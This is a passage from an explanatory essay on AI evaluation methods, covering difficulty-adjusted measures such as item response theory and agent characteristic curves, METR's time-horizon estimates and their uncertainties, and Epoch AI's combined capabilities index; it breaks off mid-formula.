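Burden and colleagues first applied this method to 68 agents from a competition, using 69 tasks. One agent, Juohmaru, had succeeded on 54% of the tasks. The method estimated its navigation ability at 2.5 on a scale that ends at 5.3, and its visual ability at 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1.9. When the researchers held back a fifth of the tasks, the inferred abilities predicted results on those tasks better than average scores did for agents with success rates between 20% and 70%. Outside that range, an agent's average score already predicted its results well.

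Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so the researchers split into two teams for a second experiment. One team simulated 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to infer these from the agents' results on a test of object permanence. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence but failed for some other reason, such as poor handling of one kind of obstacle.

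One agent had been built to show object permanence mainly in tasks with cups. The layout did not include the type of task, so the method wrongly inferred from the agent's failures in other tasks that it lacked object permanence and struggled with platforms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout, and 0.28 across all 30 agents.

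The method also missed the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with a trick such as going to the last place they had seen the reward. Bayesian inference can only compare explanations that someone has included in the model, and it needs tasks that distinguish between them. A task in which the reward keeps rolling after it disappears behind a wall would expose this trick, but a tester has to suspect the trick before thinking to include the task.

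## Replacing the average score with a curve over difficulty

Most people who publish benchmark results report only an average score. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at Cambridge and Valencia, has objected to this for more than a decade. He set out the case in a lecture, *AI Evaluation* (2014), and developed it in a journal article, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2017), and a book, *The Measure of All Minds*. He and his colleagues want testers to sort test items by difficulty and find out how far up that scale a system can get.

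### What an average depends on

The average score of a system π is

Φ(π, M, *p*) = Σ *p*(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

The sum runs over every item μ in the set M, R is the result on that item, and *p*(μ) is its weight. Whoever builds the test chooses M and *p*, so only R depends on the system being tested.

Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty, with ten items at each. Agent A solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it. Agent B solves half of the items at every level. Both score 50%. If the test's builder adds 90 items at level 1, A rises to 74% and B stays at 50%. If the builder adds them at level 10 instead, A falls to 26% and B still scores 50%. The builder can put either agent ahead without changing what the agents can do.

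In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe a growing practice of building new benchmarks from items that are hard for the latest systems. A system's average score may be lower on such a benchmark only because a larger share of the items are hard.

An average also lacks a unit. If one video game gives scores up to 1 and another gives scores up to 10,000, the second game's scores largely determine the average. Percentages avoid that problem, but one more right answer then adds the same amount whether the item was trivial or extremely hard. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, Hernández-Orallo cites his 2020 paper *On Broken Yardsticks and Measurement Scales*, asks for capabilities to have "a proper scale" and adds, "No more aggregated results only, please!" He and 14 others also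 criticized aggregate scores in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in the journal *Science*.

A high average may not even reflect an ability of the system. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. The program identified the type of each question and ran a routine written for that type, a technique known as the "big switch". Sanghi and Dowe stressed that it was not intelligent. Hernández-Orallo concludes that benchmarks often evaluate the researchers instead of their systems, because the researchers have built what they learned from the test items into the program.

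This matters less for a system with one job, such as reading addresses on envelopes, because the buyer can average over a representative sample of that work. Hernández-Orallo would keep such *task-oriented* evaluation for specialised systems, but wants *ability-oriented* evaluation for systems that people will use on tasks the systems weren't prepared for. He also applies the distinction to the BIG-Bench paper, which he co-authored with many others. According to its subtitle, the paper quantifies the capabilities of language models, but he remarks on his website that he and his co-authors measured only performance.

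### Ability and difficulty on the same scale

Educational testers have long had a way to take difficulty into account. *Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a right answer from the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the item. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, apply it to AI systems. The version with three properties per item is

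P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the system's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The *discrimination*, *a*, determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty, and *c* is the chance that a very weak system guesses the answer correctly.

If an item has a difficulty of 3, a discrimination of 1.5 and a guessing chance of 10%, a system with an ability of 2 has a 26% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 55% at an ability of 3 and 84% at an ability of 4. If guessing is impossible, a system has a 50% chance of solving any item whose difficulty equals its ability. An ability of 4 therefore identifies the items that the system is as likely to solve as to fail, which a score of 60% does not do.

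Discrimination also helps to find bad items. If an item's discrimination is negative, stronger systems do worse on it than weaker ones, which could mean the answer key is wrong.

Usually nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so software estimates both from a table of which systems solved which items. One standard method starts with a rough guess at each system's ability, such as its number of right answers. It estimates the item properties from those guesses, re-estimates the abilities from the item properties, and repeats the two steps until the model fits the data well enough.

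Once the difficulties are known, a tester can give each system items near its level, because items that it is almost certain to solve or fail provide little information. Schools and employers have used such *adaptive* tests for decades, but none of the AI benchmarks that Hernández-Orallo surveyed in 2014 was adaptive.

### The agent characteristic curve

The formula describes how the chance of solving one item changes with ability. A tester can also hold the system fixed and plot its success rate against item difficulty, which gives an *agent characteristic curve*. The curve normally starts high and falls as the items get harder. The idea is old. *From Tasks to Tests* (2017), a chapter of *The Measure of All Minds*, opens with the psychologist Edward Thorndike's definition of "altitude" as the difficulty at which someone reaches a given percentage of success.

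Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, take two numbers from this curve. *Capability* is the area under it, and *generality* is how steeply it falls. If ψ(*h*) is the system's success rate on items of difficulty *h*, its capability is

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

The area under the curve is in units of difficulty, since a success rate has no unit. Item response theory assumes the curve has a particular S-shape, but the area is defined for any shape.

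One example is an agent that learned by reinforcement in environments of increasing difficulty. Its average performance was 0.28, and its capability, the area under its curve of performance against difficulty, was 3.32. Adding more environments that were too hard for the agent would lower the average but not the capability. The capability also corresponds to a point on the difficulty scale, because an agent that solved everything up to difficulty 3.32 and nothing beyond it would have the same area under its curve.

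Agents A and B show what the two numbers contribute. If each level is one unit wide, A's area is 5 (five levels at 100%) and B's is also 5 (ten levels at 50%). Adding ten harder levels that neither agent can solve leaves both areas unchanged.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, levels 1 to 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Area, levels 1 to 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Average, levels 1 to 20 | 25% | 25% |
| Area, levels 1 to 20 | 5 | 5 |

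The averages halve and the areas stay the same. With an endless supply of harder items, the averages would approach zero. A pocket calculator can solve only a finite number of the infinitely many multiplication problems, so its success rate over all of them is zero. It still has a capability, which depends on how many digits it can handle. The 90 extra items at level 1 or level 10 would not change the areas either, because the areas depend only on the success rate at each level.

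The agents have equal capability, but A is general and B is not. Someone who knows an item's level can predict whether A will solve it, but learns nothing about whether B will. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compare an ordinary calculator with one that multiplies only even numbers. People consider the ordinary calculator general for multiplication because it handles all numbers up to a certain size, although it fails on very large ones.

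Among agents with similar areas under their curves, a steeper fall means more generality, because the curve that falls more sharply must have stayed high for longer.

Steepness proved hard to measure. Real curves are often jagged, and B's curve over 20 levels is flat until level 10 and then drops to zero at once, which a simple measure of slope could mistake for generality. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore use a quantity called *spread*:

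S = √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* = ∫ *h* · ψ(*h*) d*h*

*M* is larger when an agent's successes are on harder items. For A, *M* is 12.5 and the spread, *S*, is √(25 − 25), or 0. For B, *M* is 25 and *S* is √(50 − 25), or 5. Generality is defined as 1/*S*, so A's generality is infinite and B's is 0.2.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied both measures to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of that kind but failed on simple series that followed other patterns, which their average scores alone would not have shown.

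### The area needs a unit of difficulty

Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate their definitions with a small simulated world. An agent moves around a grid one cell at a time and has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some grids contain pits from which it cannot escape. The difficulty of a grid μ is

ħ(μ) = 1 − P(a random walker succeeds on μ)

If an agent that moves at random reaches the goal in a grid 30% of the time, the grid's difficulty is 0.7. This definition is precise, and a grid's difficulty doesn't change when someone builds a better agent. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is specialised, perhaps because its training grids usually had the goal there.

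The paper describes what to expect of such agents but doesn't report measured curves for them. By definition, the random walker's success rate at difficulty *h* is 1 − *h*. If the grids cover every difficulty from 0 to 1, the area under that line is 0.5, half of the highest possible capability. This conflicts with Burden and Hernández-Orallo's expectation that the random walker's capability would be low.

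The scale also squeezes all the hard grids together near 1. We could instead count difficulty in factors of ten, so that it is 1 if the random walker succeeds once in ten attempts, 2 if it succeeds once in 100, and so on. Both scales put the grids in the same order, but they give very different values for capability.

| Agent | Capability on the original scale | Capability in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
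| Random walker | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Solves every grid that the walker solves at least once in 1,000 attempts | 0.999 | 3 |
| Solves every grid that the walker solves at least once in a million attempts | 0.999999 | 6 |

On the original scale, the best agent is barely ahead of the middle one, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale it is twice as capable. The area under a curve has a meaningful unit only if the difficulty scale already has one. Perrier argues more generally that what counts as AI capability depends on the scales and measuring operations people choose.

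Without such a unit, even the ranking of two agents can be in doubt. If levels 6 to 10 should each count as two units, A's area is still 5 but B's rises to 7.5. If levels 1 to 5 should count double instead, A's area is 10 and B's is 7.5. A tester who knows only the order of the levels therefore cannot say which agent is more capable. This problem doesn't arise with two perfectly general agents, because the one that reaches the higher level solves everything the other does, however many units each level counts as.

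The grid definition is also hard to extend to ordinary work. A program that typed random characters would essentially never produce a valid contract, so every contract, from a one-page lease to a merger agreement, would have a difficulty of almost exactly 1.

### Generality across kinds of task

Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure of generality rewards solving as many easy tasks as possible and doesn't capture success across "wildly different areas of problem-space". If all the items are mazes, an agent with a perfect step-shaped curve is general only at mazes. A chess program could have infinite generality on a set of chess problems. A generality score therefore needs a description of the items it was measured on. Someone still has to choose those items, which raises the difficulty that Raji and colleagues identified.

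When a test mixes several kinds of item, the curve can show that there is a problem without identifying the cause. Agent B's flat curve could come from solving every maze and no word puzzles, or from erratic results on both. If B solves only the mazes, the area under its curve also depends on the share of mazes at each level, and raising that share from 50% to 80% would increase the area from 5 to 8. Agent A's area would stay at 5, because A solves every maze and word puzzle up to level 5.

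The curve thus removes the influence of how many items the builder includes at each level of difficulty. It also removes the influence of which kinds of item the builder includes, but only for agents that are already general. A tester can draw a separate curve for each kind of task, or describe each item by several demands instead of one difficulty. The measurement layouts of Burden and colleagues take the second approach, as do the ADeLe scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

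Burden and Hernández-Orallo's third factor, *control*, measures how predictable an agent's path is on items it usually solves. It doesn't fill this gap, because an agent can follow the same efficient route through every maze and still be useless at other tasks.

The grid world contains only one kind of task, so it cannot test whether the approach works for systems that write, calculate and hold conversations. For those systems, a single curve requires a common scale on which a level 5 proof is as hard as a level 5 translation.

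### Where the difficulties come from

A tester can take the difficulties from other systems' results, from the task itself or from human results.

One way to measure difficulty is to count an item as hard if most other systems fail it. This works for any kind of item that enough systems have attempted, and it is how item response theory usually estimates difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also relies on comparisons between models.

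The weakness is that the difficulties depend on which systems are in the data. Suppose nine of ten models can do a certain sum but not a certain proof, and the tenth, a specialist, can do the proof but not the sum. The sum looks easier than the proof. If someone adds 20 copies of the specialist, 70% of the models solve the proof and only 30% solve the sum, so the order reverses. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn of this effect because AI systems, unlike human test-takers, are so easy to copy.

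This source also needs a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest far more than 200 test-takers for an item response model. If the difficulties come from elsewhere, one system and five items are enough to calculate a capability, though the result would be very imprecise. An item response model also cannot rank items that no system has solved against each other.

*When AI Difficulty Is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) reduces the need for data by training ordinary regression models to predict an item's difficulty. When a system fails an item, the prediction helps a tester judge whether the item was hard or something else went wrong. But the regression models are trained on difficulties that came from a particular set of systems, so their predictions still depend on that set.

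Difficulty could be measured by a property of the task itself, such as the number of digits or carries in an addition problem or the size of a maze. Such measures are available before any system takes the test and stay the same afterwards.

Hernández-Orallo has looked for a measure of difficulty that would apply to many kinds of task. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, so a regular pattern is simple and a random one is complex. No program can calculate it in every case, but in the 1990s he used a computable variant to build the C-test, in which the test-taker continues a series of letters. The series *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9 and continues with *m*. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a complexity of 12. It interleaves two simpler series (*a, z, y, x* and *a, c, e*), so the next letter is *g*. People did worse on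 the more complex series, even though he had not used human results to set the difficulties.

The complexity of a task can differ from that of its solution. A thousand-page file may be very complex, but the task of counting its pages has a simple solution. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), Hernández-Orallo therefore bases a task's difficulty on the complexity of an acceptable solution.

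Someone still has to choose a measure of difficulty, and reasonable measures can rank the same programs differently. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. They first defined a flower's difficulty as the share of its ten most similar flowers that belonged to other species, and a neural network ranked as the most capable program. They then reanalyzed the same answers, defining difficulty as the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. This time the most capable program was a linear discriminant, a much simpler statistical method.

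A measure can also miss what makes a task hard for the agent. In a memory test, ten rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours to remember. For most of the rats, the curve was nearly flat. The rats may have been erratic, or the number of odours may have had little to do with the difficulty. We cannot tell from the curve alone whether a system lacks generality or the measure of difficulty is poor. The same doubt arises with people. In a study of 496 people solving mazes, about 13% did worse on the supposedly easier mazes than on the harder ones.

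For most professional work, no good measure of this kind exists. The length of a legal brief or the number of lines in a program is easy to measure, but a short brief on an unsettled point of law may be harder to write than a long one on a routine matter.

A tester can measure an item's difficulty by the share of people who solve it or, as METR does, by the time people need. Readers can understand these measures because they have some idea of how hard a task is if most adults can do it, whereas a complexity of 12 means nothing to them.

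But the results depend on which people take part, since a calculus problem that most adults can't solve is routine for an engineer. Difficulty for people also doesn't reliably predict difficulty for a machine, as shown by the models that made mistakes on easy sums and anagrams. The same items may also measure something different in a machine than in people, as they did with the program that passed IQ tests.

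Human success rates also stop being useful for the hardest problems. Any two open conjectures have a human success rate of zero, so the rate cannot show which is harder. AI systems have now proved some open conjectures, and a scale based on human success cannot measure how much harder these were than the hardest problems humans had solved.

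## Using human working time as the unit of difficulty

Almost any professional programmer can correct a typo on a web page or, given a few days, write a small database. The success rate is close to 100% for both tasks, so another measure, such as working time, is needed to show which is harder. METR rates its tasks by the working time a skilled person needs, and describes each model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a given probability. Hours are familiar to everyone and have a true zero. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* has compared METR's chart of horizons against release dates to Moore's law.

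### From stopwatch to horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically has about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate.

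The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds and none takes more than 30 hours. Each model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory without the guessing term, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from timing people, so adding another model to the data doesn't change them.

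Software searches for the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most likely. To stop large task families from dominating the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The length of task that the model completes with any other probability *p* follows from the same curve:

*t*ₚ = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

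Take a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. For 80% success the bracket is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1 it would be 3 hours. The shallower slope gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
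| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The same formula puts the 99% horizon at 20 seconds, a figure that depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Nothing in the theory of problem solving requires a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical puzzles, calls the logistic curve a convenient form and compares it with exponential decay, which would be expected if a model had the same chance of going wrong in every hour's worth of human work. The two curves gave similar rankings of the models and horizons of similar magnitude, but they can differ considerably at 80% success. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours under exponential decay and 1.2 hours under the logistic curve.

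### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success can also differ from 50% on individual 12-hour tasks. GPT-5 always solved some tasks near its horizon and never solved others.

The people whom METR times are also new to the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in 20 minutes, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

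The task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

Finally, the tasks are mostly about software, and they are tidier than most jobs. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In other fields METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Human time may not measure difficulty well in every field. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions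 about videos. One can still fit a curve to such data and calculate a horizon, but it wouldn't help much in predicting which tasks the model can do.

### Claude Opus 4.6 at the top of the scale

In early 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she did not take the point estimate literally. Her colleague David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI).

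Locating the task length at which success falls to 50% requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The 228-task suite introduced in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR calculates the interval by randomly resampling families, tasks and attempts, with repeats, and refitting the curve each time. If a draw leaves out a few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, little evidence remains of the length at which its success falls to 50%. This is why the upper limit is more than five times the estimate, while the lower limit is a little under half of it.

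In a note from March 2026, METR recalculated the figure under several other assumptions.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors in the lengths | 5 h 20 min |

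About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Removing them changed most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time. Contamination would be an obvious explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 is good at that type of problem in general. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. If so, the private-only figure is no more accurate than the original, and the gap of nearly five hours between them suggests that both are very uncertain.

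The second row of the table is stranger, because a better record on easy tasks *lowers* the horizon. This happens because the software that fits the curve penalizes it for each result by minus the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave that result. The penalty for a failure is 0.7 if the predicted chance of success was 50%, but 6.9 if it was 99.9%. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. A flatter curve reduced the penalty for those failures, so the software produced one, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. There were too few very long tasks to offset this.

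When METR changed those failures to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. These figures imply that the curve became steeper, with its slope rising from about 0.6 to a little over 0.9. The 12-hour figure was therefore partly the result of mistakes on tasks lasting a few minutes, and those mistakes have no obvious bearing on whether a model can do a day's work.

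A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. The software included a *regularization* term, which penalized steep slopes and so flattened every curve. METR's correction on 3 March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

When METR also tried a range of other curves, the results for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fitting, apparently because the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each model.

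### Errors in the human times

The length of a task is an estimate. METR used tasks that several people completed to calculate that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. A task that took one person six hours could therefore easily have a true length of two hours or 18. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor to about 1.6, but most of the longest tasks have no timed attempts to average. For tasks with only an expert's estimate, the factor is about four.

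The tasks at the top of the list are there partly because their lengths were overestimated, so errors of this kind do not simply cancel out. A model that solves a task listed at 20 hours may have solved one that takes 10. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added further random errors to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to the case of no error. The result suggested that the standard method overstated the horizon of Opus 4.6 and that the estimate should be cut by 25% to 40%. This correction is rough, and METR could not exclude a cut of zero or of 60%.

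Failed human attempts bias the figures in the other direction. METR averages only the successful times, and people who give up after a long struggle would probably have needed longer than those who finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of people could matter more. If everyone METR hired were faster or slower than the intended professional by the typical difference between individuals, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

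METR's trend is much less sensitive to these errors. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If every task length is double its true value, every horizon is doubled too, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

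Changing the tasks has a larger effect on the trend than correcting their lengths. METR compared the 228-task suite with the 170-task version it replaced:

| | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

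The models had not changed, and METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Extending the post-2023 trends for a year gives predicted growth by a factor of 4.6 with the old suite and 6.9 with the new one.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on the results of 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of time with a flexible function *f*, which can bend to fit the data:

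log( P / (1 − P) ) = α − β · *f*(log *t*)

Each model has its own ability, α, while β and *f* are the same for all of them. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so on average a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for a model than one that takes a few minutes.

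On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first rise is much easier to achieve. Hours are a ratio scale for the length of tasks, but multiplying the length by the same amount does not add the same difficulty each time. A thermometer with a narrow stretch in its tube would have the same fault, since a slight rise in temperature would move the mercury much further there.

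Their version also predicted results on unseen task families better than a METR-style curve did, on all 12 measures they tried. The improvement was largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The two curves were nearly the same for the strongest models, so the flat stretch mainly affects the earlier part of the trend. But it shows that the relationship between time and difficulty can change along the scale. Nobody knows whether that relationship stays linear beyond 30 hours, and a linear fit could not detect a second flat stretch there.

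Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real software work and that human time means the same thing for every task. Their analysis therefore tests the unit but leaves open whether METR is measuring the right things.

### Week-long tasks and questions of judgment

By May 2026, models had become too capable for the suite, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR responded on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones.

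*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under the seven-month doubling that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

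Tasks of this length give the curve data to fit beyond 30 hours, but they make timing people even more expensive. Thirty tasks of 40 hours each, with four people per task, would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of one person's working time. Estimates cost less, but if they are as rough as those in the earlier suite, a task estimated at 40 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160. At the present rate of growth, a 40-hour horizon would become a 400-hour one within a year, and the suite's tasks would again be too short.

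Some of the new tasks require judgment, so METR cannot score them with a program. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The grades have still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

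These results are hard to put on the same chart as the horizons because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are steps on an ordinal scale, which can show improvement but not its rate. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. This matters because developers can most easily train models on tasks with automatic checks, such as coding and mathematics. The horizon has mostly measured work of that kind, so it may have tracked the abilities that improve fastest.

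Data from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the same models on work within the companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do in practice.

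The comparison is weaker than those ratios suggest. Naam's METR-style figures are estimates from another scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password or an impossible request. Suppose 15% of the tasks in an office are like this. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others. For the model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon falls from 71 minutes to 7, although its ability has not changed. The 50% horizon falls only from 12 hours to 6.6 hours. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would fall by a factor of four instead of ten. Such tasks could therefore account for much of the gap Naam describes, though probably not all of it, but for an employer they are still part of the job.

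### Exponential hours and steady gains

Even if every horizon were measured exactly, exponential growth in hours would not show that ability is growing exponentially, because the time humans need may itself grow exponentially with difficulty. For example, if a person trying every combination takes an hour to open a three-digit lock, a four-digit lock takes 10 hours and a five-digit lock takes 100. If a machine can open locks with one more digit each year, its horizon grows tenfold a year, while its ability, measured in digits, rises by one.

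Evidence suggests that METR's tasks behave somewhat like the lock. *BRIDGE* (2026) used item response theory to estimate how hard each task is for AI systems, and compared the estimates with the time humans take. Each unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, and a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time accounted for 81% of the variation. On that line, five units of difficulty separate a one-minute task from a task of about one hour, and five more lead to about 58 hours.

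Nguyen and Fithian found a similar result when they plotted each model's ability, α, instead of its horizon. After they rescaled the axis, the points almost coincided with the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), matching them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. The straight line on METR's logarithmic chart therefore also shows ability rising by roughly equal amounts each year.

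This supports the objection only in part, because both analyses use the logarithm of the odds of success (log-odds) as their unit, and nobody has shown that equal steps in log-odds are equal amounts of ability. The same results can be described as exponential growth in task length or as steady growth in log-odds.

The best reply is that the cost of work depends on how long it takes. An engineer paid $100 an hour costs $100 for a one-hour task and $4,000 for a 40-hour one. The company paying the engineer doesn't care whether AI got from the first task to the second through a revolution in machine intelligence or five modest improvements. Anyone asking when AI could take over a month-long project also needs a measure in months, and an answer in log-odds would be useless to them. This reply justifies using hours as a unit for the tasks a model can do, as long as nobody then describes a model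 with twice the horizon as twice as intelligent.

A model's time horizon does not measure how much money it saves. Suppose a model has a 40-hour horizon, meaning that it succeeds on half of the tasks that take an engineer 40 hours. An engineer needs 10 hours to check each attempt and must do the task themselves when the model fails. On average, the company saves 20 hours of work per task and spends 10 on checking, for a net saving of 10 hours.

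## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Timing people is slow and expensive, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead reuses models' existing scores on other people's tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results on 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to the organisation's *Overview*.

One number can summarise 41 benchmarks only if the benchmarks largely agree on which models are better. Raji and colleagues left open whether scores on different tasks are correlated, and for recent language models they mostly are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding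 tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

### Why scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind the pattern. *Factor analysis*, the method that grew out of his work, looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce the observed correlations. If there is only one factor, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* should be

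*r*ᵢⱼ = λᵢ · λⱼ

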